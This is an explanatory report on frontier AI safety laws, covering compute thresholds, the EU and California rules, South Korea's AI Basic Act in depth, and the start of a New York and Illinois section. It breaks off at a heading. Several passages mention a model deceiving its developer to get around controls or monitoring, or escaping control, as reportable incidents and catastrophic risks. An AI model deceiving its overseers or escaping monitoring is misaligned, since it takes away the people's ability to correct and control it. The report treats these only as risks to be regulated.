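# Safety and Disclosure Duties for Frontier AI Developers Outside the EU and California

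## What a frontier AI law asks for and when it applies

Frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these laws require disclosure but not a licence. A developer must write down which severe risks it tests for, publish results when it releases a model, and notify an authority of serious incidents. Such duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's, and other governments are developing their own.

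### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool that summarises medical notes may all run on the same one. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave eight examples from March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, but newer models have since overtaken all eight.

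That list is more out of date on models than on the companies behind them. Five of the companies are American (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the other three are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points to cost in *Toward a Federal Framework*, saying that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and ability to raise money that this work takes. So most governments that want a say over frontier models are writing rules for foreign companies.

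Much AI regulation covers how AI is used. South Korea, for instance, requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI, according to an AFP overview in The Star's *Brave new world*. Frontier AI laws add duties for the developer.

One reason is that a model's dangerous capabilities carry over to every product built on it. If a model can help someone break into computer networks, rules for hiring or hospital software don't address that ability. One recent example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company released to a restricted group in April 2026 and which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this led a White House that had opposed AI regulation to consider government review of models before release. Some dangers also arise before anyone outside the company uses a model. A thief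 can copy it from the company's servers, or the company's own internal deployment can go wrong.

The other reason is that developers hold the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. Disclosure duties are meant to ease this dilemma by having companies design their own safety practices and show the evidence for them, which public bodies then check.

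The argument from evidence seems the stronger of the two. Experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, and people who think them remote have less reason to accept special rules for developers. But those people also need test results to show that they are right. Under either argument, rules about uses are still needed, because a safe model can be built into a badly designed hiring tool.

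### The duties that recur

CSIS compared six US state bills (one vetoed), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. In all nine, the developer writes and follows a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks it tests for, at what level of risk it acts, and what it then does. The developer also assesses its models for those risks, takes measures to reduce them, and publishes the framework, usually with sensitive parts blacked out.

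The framework covers the company's general practice. The company also publishes a model report when it releases a particular model, giving that model's test results and safeguards. Many companies already publish something similar, called a "system card" or "model card", and California accepts such a document if it contains the required information.

An incident report notifies an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. An incident can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. California's list of reportable incidents, for example, includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

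Independent evaluation means that someone other than the developer tests the model or audits the developer's safety claims. It has been harder to enact than any other duty on the usual list. Legislators removed it from both the New York and California bills before the governors signed them, according to CSIS, but Illinois kept it.

Laws also commonly require developers to secure model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without doing the months of work needed to train it, and the copy usually lacks the safeguards. Most frameworks also protect whistleblowers, so that employees can report dangers or violations to the authorities without losing their jobs. This protection places little burden on developers, though New York's legislators dropped it from their final text.

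### Four kinds of trigger

Governments use four methods to decide which developers a frontier AI law covers, so that its duties don't fall on every start-up with a chatbot.

A compute threshold is based on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. This measure is convenient because the developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

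A law can also apply based on a company's revenue or its spending on training. California's current law has a revenue test. A bill before the Michigan legislature would use spending instead. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost over $5 million in compute if the developer's models had together cost over $100 million in the previous 12 months. The $5 million threshold seems aimed at cheap but powerful models like DeepSeek's R1.

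A capability threshold is based on what the model can do when tested, for example how well it can hack or act without supervision. This comes closest to what lawmakers are worried about. But a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until the model exists and someone has tested it.

Finally, an authority can designate a specific model or company as covered by the law, usually in combination with another trigger. President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI combines designation with a capability threshold. Under the order, agencies set up a classified benchmarking process, and the National Security Agency then determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Cooperation with the government after designation is voluntary. The order does not require licensing,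 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### How to count training compute

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives a rule of thumb that is common in the field:

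C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

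One of the Commission's worked examples is a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text. Its training compute is six times 3.8 × 10^9 times 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 if trained on about 17 trillion tokens. With a tenth of the parameters and the same text, the total would be 10^25. This formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the full count gives too high a figure.

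A developer can also start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Compute can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

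This second formula also shows that the thresholds are total numbers of operations, not speeds. People often misread "10^26 FLOPs" as a speed because "FLOPs" looks like "FLOPS", the usual abbreviation for floating-point operations *per second*. CSIS expands the abbreviation that way in an otherwise careful comparison. The total depends on both speed and time, so a slow cluster that runs for a year can cross the same threshold as a fast one that runs for a month. If the thresholds were speeds, the laws would cover no one, because performing 10^26 operations per second would take about a hundred billion H100s running at full capacity, far more than any developer has.

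Which compute counts toward the total depends partly on the law. The EU counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), even samples the developer throws away. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the compute that went into a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. It allows the developer's estimate to be off by 30 per cent. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

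In both places, the developer supplies the figure. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of verifying it.

### Where the number 10^26 came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" foundation models, which have both civilian and security applications. The companies had to report their training plans, who owned the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

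The order required the Secretary to define which models the reporting requirement covered and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Legislators have since copied the 10^26 threshold, which was originally a temporary measure.

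The same section had a separate test for computing clusters, based on speed rather than total operations. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The two numbers appear a few lines apart, which has probably added to the confusion described above. A cluster at that threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity, and about 23 days at half capacity.

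President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but CSIS describes its threshold as still the reference point for most US state bills. CSIS also describes the threshold as a benchmark for the people who were negotiating the EU's rules around the time the order was issued.

### The two reference points: the EU and California

The EU's AI Act has a top tier for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can dispute this, and the Commission then accepts or rejects its arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as technology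 advances.

All developers of general-purpose models in the EU must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as set out in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on these duties. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

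*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers two tiers of developer and places heavier duties on the larger ones. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

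All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and include summaries of their risk assessments in the model reports. They must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal deployment, by default every three months.

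These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The EU's rules also cover areas such as large-scale manipulation and fundamental rights.

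The tenfold gap between the two compute thresholds affects how many models each one captures. As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in data from the research group Epoch AI. On those figures, the EU's presumption applied to about eighteen models and California's threshold to three. The true numbers were probably higher, because these are outside estimates that depend on how much developers reveal about their training.

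### Which rules apply today

Far fewer countries have frontier AI laws in operation than the dozen that news coverage can suggest, and a law that is "in force" may not yet be enforceable. The EU's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. California's law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

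New York and Illinois have enacted laws that do not yet apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Its whistleblower protection and disclosures to the state begin in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 for the safety framework and the audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

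A bill proposed in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require audits and incident reports nationwide and override state laws on model development, according to the consultancy EY. Britain has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, according to Ansari. The entries below for South Korea, China, Japan and Vietnam follow AFP's overview in The Star. These countries' measures are broader than a frontier AI law, and "in force" does not mean that a country has all the duties described above.

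| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (reference point) | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California (reference point) | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted, applies from January 2027 |
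| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted, applies in stages from January 2027 and January 2028 |
| United States (federal) | Executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers |
| United States (federal) | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 | Proposed |
| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Operating by agreement, no statute |
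| Australia | Six duties for developers | Announced in November 2026 |
| China | Registration of models, content and labelling rules | In force |
| Japan | Voluntary guidelines | In place, without penalties |
| Vietnam | Artificial intelligence law | In force since March 2026 |
| Canada | Bill C-34 | Proposed |
| Brazil | Artificial intelligence bill | Proposed |

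## South Korea: the AI Basic Act

South Korea regulates frontier models through one article of a much broader law. The Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, or AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its Enforcement Decree, the regulation that fills in the details, took effect the same day, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Most of the Act promotes the AI industry. The contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) covers start-ups, specialists, training data and data centres before the duties of companies in Articles 31 to 36. Article 32, on safety, is meant for the most capable models. It uses the 10^26 threshold that began as a stopgap in President Biden's order, but the decree adds two further conditions that make it unclear whether Article 32 covers any model.

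### Generative, high-impact and high-performance AI

*A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by Eichen, describes the Act's three regulatory tracks. The law firm Cooley sets out what each requires.

The generative track is about transparency. A company offering generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses AI, and must label the product's output. If sound, images or video are hard to tell from human work, the notice must be clear.

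The high-impact track depends on what people use the AI for. It covers systems that significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in fields such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and biometric analysis. The company must first work out whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the ministry to decide. If the system qualifies, the company must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, summarise its training data, adopt a plan to protect users, arrange for human oversight and keep records. The company must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights, which is weaker than a duty to assess it.

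High-performance AI is the Korean term for systems above the compute threshold, and this is the track that resembles the laws of California and the EU. The term is easily confused with "high-impact" AI, and some English accounts add to the confusion by translating "high-impact" as "high-risk". A small model that screens job applicants can be high-impact even if it is far below the compute threshold. A hospital assistant built on a frontier model might fall under all three tracks.

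The Act applies to companies that develop and provide AI and to companies that build it into their products or services. Cooley warns that these categories don't match the EU's "provider" and "deployer". The Act also covers systems outside South Korea, including those of foreign frontier developers, if they affect users or markets in the country. It exempts AI for national security.

### The layers of rules under Article 32

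Article 32 is short, and a company has to read it together with several other documents. The ministry announced a formal draft of the enforcement decree on 12 November 2025 and took comments until 22 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. An earlier draft had circulated in September, and many English summaries still describe one of the two drafts. This does not affect the compute threshold. Cooley took its figure of 10^26 from the ministry's notice of the draft, and accounts of the decree from August and November 2026 give the same number.

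Article 32 leaves the methods for carrying out the safety duty to a ministerial notice, the most detailed layer of the rules. The notice would bind companies, and the ministry was consulting on a draft in August 2026. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) reviews the draft clause by clause. BSA is a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

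| Layer | What it settles for high-performance AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 32 | The duties themselves | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Enforcement Decree | Which systems the duties cover | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Ministry guidelines | Advice on meeting the duties | In place, not binding |
| Safety notice | How to count compute, who is responsible, deadlines for incident reports | Draft, out for comment in August 2026 |

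BSA complains that the draft doesn't explain how the notice would relate to the existing guidelines. It also wants the ministry to hold back the notice until a working group has answered questions about Article 32. The ministry set up the group, which includes BSA, in March 2026 to find parts of the Act that need improving. Its members are academics, industry associations and civil society organisations, and they are expected to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether the duty should attach to models or to systems, and who should bear it. Waiting would spare companies from preparing twice, but it would also leave a law that is already in force without binding instructions until the group finishes.

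### Three conditions, all of them required

A system falls under Article 32 only if it meets three conditions in the decree:

- *Compute.* The cumulative compute used to train it is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- *Technology.* Its makers have built it, and run it, with the most advanced AI technology.
- *Risk.* It could have a widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

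*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (Kim, 2026), a November overview of frontier AI rules, states explicitly that a system must meet all three criteria, and BSA's account of the decree agrees. Summaries that give only the compute figure therefore make the law look broader than it is. BSA also does this later in the same document, where it describes any AI trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as in scope.

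In South Korea, crossing the 10^26 threshold meets only one of the three conditions, and the other two have no defined measurement. In California, crossing the same threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. In the EU, crossing a lower threshold creates a presumption that the developer can dispute. Article 33 of the South Korean Act provides a procedure for confirming that a system is high-impact, but the Act's table of contents lists no such article for high-performance AI. A developer can apparently decide for itself that its model poses no widespread risk, at least until the ministry disagrees.

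Taken literally, the technology condition could let a model drop out of the law because its rivals improved, even if millions of people still used it and it was as dangerous as before. Its training compute would stay the same, but its technology would no longer be among the most advanced. This may be deliberate, since it keeps the law focused on frontier models.

BSA points out that neither the Act nor the draft notice clearly specifies whether the duties apply to AI models or to AI systems, which leaves it unclear which of them must meet the risk condition. One language model may run inside hundreds of systems, such as translation apps and chatbots. Because training compute is a property of the model, BSA wants the ministry to confirm that the duties apply to models. But the danger to life or rights often depends on the system in which the model is used. The decree therefore combines a compute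 test that suits models with a risk test that suits systems, and a simple clarification may not fix this.

### Counting compute after someone modifies the model

The draft notice would count "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", but a company could leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the AI's capabilities. This is close to the approach of the EU and California but less detailed; BSA notes that the draft does not define "substantial contribution".

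The duties apply to the developer of a covered AI and to any company that turns an AI into a covered one through a "substantial modification", a term that is also undefined. BSA worries about a company that fine-tunes another developer's model and pushes total training compute over the threshold. That company would have all the duties, including assessing risks from the original training, even though it has no access to the training data, the architecture, the evaluation results or the known limitations. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32, because its own model was below the threshold.

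The complaint about who bears the burden is fair, but the case must be rare if compute is what matters. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 1/170,000 of the threshold, so a modification of this size could push a model over only if it was already just below. A company that added a tenth of the threshold, 10^25 FLOP, would be running its own training programme, and placing the burden on it would hardly be unfair.

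Ordinary businesses seem more likely to become subject to the duties by a different route. Suppose a model has passed 10^26 FLOP and uses the latest technology, but its developer offers it only for uses that pose no widespread danger. Another company then adapts it to help run a power grid. The compute has barely changed, but the adapted system may now meet the risk condition, and the draft could be read as giving the second company all the duties. BSA's proposed remedy would also work here, because it would limit a modifier's duties to the risks its own modification creates and would not make the original developer automatically responsible for what others do later.

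### The life-cycle duties

A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, from development through operation. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The content required by Article 32 is similar to that of the safety frameworks in other laws, but developers submit the results to the minister and have no duty to publish them. California makes large developers publish their frameworks, so researchers, journalists and rivals can compare them and notice when a company breaks its own rules. Article 32 also leaves the submission date to the notice. Until a binding notice is in place, a company can know that it must submit a report to the ministry without knowing when.

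The ministry can draw on the AI Safety Institute, which South Korea set up in November 2024, before the Act became law, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Article 12 now gives the institute a statutory basis, and Cooley describes its task as evaluating AI risk and developing standards. But Article 32 makes the company that built a model responsible for assessing it, and does not require independent evaluation, a duty that American legislatures have found very hard to pass.

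Internal deployment may be another gap. The Act's definition of a developer, in Cooley's summary, covers businesses that "develop and provide" AI. Kim (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, argued at a seminar on 16 November 2026 that "provide" could be read too narrowly. For example, a bank that screens loan applications with AI it built itself might conclude that the Act doesn't apply to it, because it provides customers with loans, not AI. Kang argued that the law should rule out this reading, though she didn't claim the reading was correct. The same word could matter for a frontier developer that uses a powerful model only internally. California requires large developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from such internal use.

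### Reporting incidents

According to BSA, the draft notice defines risk by how likely AI is to violate someone's life, body or fundamental rights, and how severe the harm could be. It defines a safety incident as a case in which a malfunction or something similar makes such a risk real, or causes serious harm to public safety.

The company would report in three stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, it would notify the ministry. Within seven days of that first report, it would describe its initial response. Within 15 days, it would report how it handled the incident, giving the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures (including the removal of any remaining risk) and a plan to prevent a repeat.

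This definition is wider than California's list because it covers fundamental rights in the South Korean constitution, which go far beyond physical safety. BSA lists equality, freedom of occupation, privacy, freedom of expression and property among them, and asks which infringements would be serious enough to report. The definition is also narrower in that it requires someone to have been harmed. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable in California before any damage occurs, but it wouldn't obviously meet the South Korean definition. Near misses provide much of the available evidence about the risks that worry frontier researchers most, so leaving them out seems more serious than the vagueness BSA complains of.

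BSA also objects that the draft doesn't say whether the reporting deadline runs from when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or has confirmed one. BSA wants it to run from confirmation. This would give companies certainty, but a company could then put off the deadline by investigating slowly. BSA also makes the objection, which is hard to dispute, that a developer may never hear of an incident at a customer's business and shouldn't be liable for failing to report what it couldn't have known.

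BSA also considers the deadlines too short, an objection that is stronger for the final report than for the first. It says that the EU and California allow considerably longer for a first report. But California also requires notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU deadlines that BSA cites come from the rules on high-risk systems, not those on general-purpose models. The first South Korean report would only have to state that an incident has occurred, which a company can do while it is still investigating. For the final report, finding out why a large model misbehaved can take much longer than 15 days, and a company forced to name a cause by then may name the wrong one. BSA proposes a final report "as soon as practicable", with no fixed limit. An interim report at 15 days and a later final one would also give companies time to investigate,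 while still holding them to a deadline.

Its last argument is that companies may assess fewer risks if they must report every assessed risk that comes true, however minor. The ministry could reduce this danger by listing specific harms, such as death, serious injury or large financial loss, as BSA recommends.

### Domestic representatives, fines and the grace period

A foreign AI company without a physical office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds, which Cooley gives as follows:

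| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | Over 1 trillion won (about $681 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | Over 10 billion won |
| Average daily users in South Korea, last three months of the previous year | Over 1 million |

The representative is legally responsible for answering the government's inquiries and for safety reports. The thresholds for needing one are based on business size rather than training compute, so a company can need a representative without having any high-performance AI. A foreign laboratory with a very capable model but modest revenue and few South Korean users could fall under Article 32 without needing a representative in the country.

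Administrative fines go up to 30 million won (about $21,000). Cooley lists three grounds: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Violating Article 32 is not one of them. A developer that neglects its risk assessments would face a fine only if the ministry found the problem and ordered a correction, and the developer then ignored the order.

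The maximum fine of 30 million won hardly matters to a frontier developer. A company with just enough total revenue to need a representative would lose at most 0.003 per cent of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine developers up to 3 per cent. The ministry's stronger power is the corrective order, which lets it suspend a service that threatens safety. Losing the South Korean market for a month would cost a large AI company far more than the fine. It is unclear whether the ministry would use this power against a popular American chatbot.

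The ministry said it would give companies a one-year grace period on fines, which puts the earliest fines at 22 January 2027. Companies have still had to comply with the Act since it took effect. The delay drew criticism while the decree was still a draft, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Whether the threshold catches anyone

When the Act took effect, science ministry officials acknowledged that no model then in operation, South Korean or foreign, met the criteria for high-performance AI. No model has been publicly identified as covered since. BSA's August 2026 filing discusses the duties as something companies would have to prepare for, although OpenAI is a BSA member. Kim's November overview explains the conditions but names no system that meets them.

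If the high-performance track is still empty, compute alone can no longer explain why. By May 2026 CSIS had counted three models that outside estimates put above 10^26 FLOP, and developers have since released many larger and more capable ones. The likely reasons are the other two conditions, the lack of a binding notice, or a ministry in no hurry to apply the law. A company may also have submitted results without announcing it, because Article 32 doesn't make submissions public.

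One defence of so narrow a rule is that the government intended it to be narrow. Kim describes the government as weighing compute, technical level and expected harm together, so that high compute alone doesn't bring a company under the law. South Korea is also paying to build its own models, so it has an obvious reason to avoid burdening them. And a duty that covers no models does no harm while the ministry learns. This defence was more convincing in January than it is in December. The safety duty is meant for the most advanced AI in the world but applies to none of it, so it is failing to serve its purpose, whatever the cause.

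The opposite criticism is that compute is the wrong thing to measure. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Kim and Omar (2025) praised the Act's measures for promoting industry. But they criticised the compute threshold, labelling and the high-impact category as process-based reporting duties that add paperwork without making companies more accountable. The objection has some force against Article 32, since the duty ends with a filing to the ministry. It is weaker against incident reports, which give the government information it would not otherwise have. It also leaves open what should replace compute. A capability threshold would target the danger more directly but require more testing and paperwork.

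### The people AI affects

Rights groups and lawyers have mostly criticised the high-impact track, because it is more likely to affect people. They argue that the government narrowed the Act through the decree. The Act names ten sectors, including energy, drinking water and healthcare, and allows the decree to add more. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the draft decree added none and limited "significant impact" to a few specific cases. The draft notably omitted surveillance AI.

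If the bank in Kang's example decides that it isn't an AI provider, it may also decide that it needn't tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who don't know that a machine scored them have little reason to challenge the score. Kang found similar doubts about AI that sets insurance premiums or invests money automatically, and about cases in which an employee makes the final decision after looking at an AI score. She wanted the law to be clear enough that companies can predict whether these uses count as high-impact, but she didn't ask for all of them to count.

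Speaking about compensation at the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said the Act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators or to help people who suffer harm. AI agents make responsibility harder to assign because an agent may take many steps in a short time, and nobody may be able to tell which one went wrong. He called for records that allow investigators to reconstruct an accident, and for a distinction between actions that need prior human approval and those an agent may take alone. But he warned against adding rules merely because a problem seems likely, and wanted their social and economic effects assessed first.

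Six months after the Act took effect, companies were also complaining that the criteria for high-impact AI were still unclear, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The ministry responded in September by starting to revise its guidelines, with more concrete criteria and clearer duties to manage risk and protect users, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the country needed responsible development more than a slower pace.

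Clearer guidelines should help companies, and they may help Kang's loan applicant if they address AI that a company uses internally. They don't help Jeong's accident victims, and they can't extend coverage to more sectors, as some critics want, because that requires changing the decree or the Act.

### Amendments and bills in 2026

The National Assembly has amended the Act several times, mainly to promote AI. It passed one set of changes on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. Some of these changes applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest from 21 July, together with a revised decree (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). The July changes encourage public bodies to buy AI products and support groups with poor access to AI, such as job seekers and farmers. A further amendment requires those who build training data in government projects to make it available through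 a national hub. On 13 October, Lee (2026) reported its passage in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*.

Bills on safety have not advanced as far. Assembly members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. On 7 August, seven were with the Assembly's science committee and two were still at public notice.

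The most important of these bills for frontier developers came from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and his co-sponsors on 3 August. It would allow the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the Act has general rules on high-impact AI but no proper system for dangerous models or the cyber threats they pose.

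Designation would avoid several weaknesses of Article 32. The government could designate a model built for hacking even if it was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, and nobody would have to guess whether the law covered it. But designation would also give the government discretion, and companies would want to know what evidence it needs and how they could contest a decision. A designation might also reveal to attackers which models are worth stealing.

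Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party had introduced a bill on AI agents on 25 June. It would require companies to set limits on an agent's authority in advance and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when the agent connects to outside systems. These duties would depend on what a product does rather than on its training compute, so they would apply to many companies that Article 32 does not cover. The bill would also address part of Jeong's concern, because an accident is easier to investigate when there is a written record of what the agent was allowed to do.

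Among the other bills, one from Chae Hyun-il would require public bodies to carry out security reviews and control access before they use AI. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, would treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Two bills would change the labelling rules by exempting simple edits, such as colour correction, and dividing the work between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service companies, who would add visible ones.

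### The November decision to amend existing laws first

On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, adopted a framework for AI legislation, partly because of the volume of bills. Members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months of the current Assembly, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous one (Kim, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

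Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. The main exception is defence and national security, where the government will consider a separate law because the Basic Act doesn't apply. For companies, the emphasis is on clarifying existing standards instead of adding duties. But if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and existing law can't deal with it, the government intends to legislate quickly.

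This makes the prospects of the two safety bills hard to judge. Both amend the Basic Act, which is the form the committee prefers, but they also add duties, which it wants to avoid. The designation bill faces a further problem because it concerns national security, which the government may prefer to address in the separate law. However, the framework guides ministries, while the sponsors are members of the Assembly and remain free to pursue the bills. Recent cyberattacks by people using AI agents might give them the evidence of real danger that the exception requires.

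The framework suggests that work on Article 32 will focus on finishing the notice and settling the definitions, with little support for a stricter threshold. The committee also set up a task force on cyber resilience, which is to produce a system for diagnosing AI security by March 2027, and one on superintelligence, which is to find ten additions to the national AI action plan by June.

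## New York and Illinois: state laws in the United States

South Korea has a national law on frontier models, though it may not cover any of them. The US Congress has not enacted one, and the June 2026 executive order leaves cooperation voluntary. The binding duties come from state laws. California's already applies, and those of New York and Illinois start to apply on 1 January 2027.

This comparison of national rules includes the New York and Illinois laws because they reach many of the companies that other governments are trying to regulate. Most of the leading frontier developers are American. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. It therefore covers a San Francisco company if New Yorkers use its model. On a literal reading, it also covers a Chinese company whose open-weight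 model runs on a server in Brooklyn, though the state might struggle to collect a fine. No large developer is likely to give up its New York customers to avoid writing a safety framework, and officials in other countries can also read the framework once it is on a public website.

### How the RAISE Act changed after it passed

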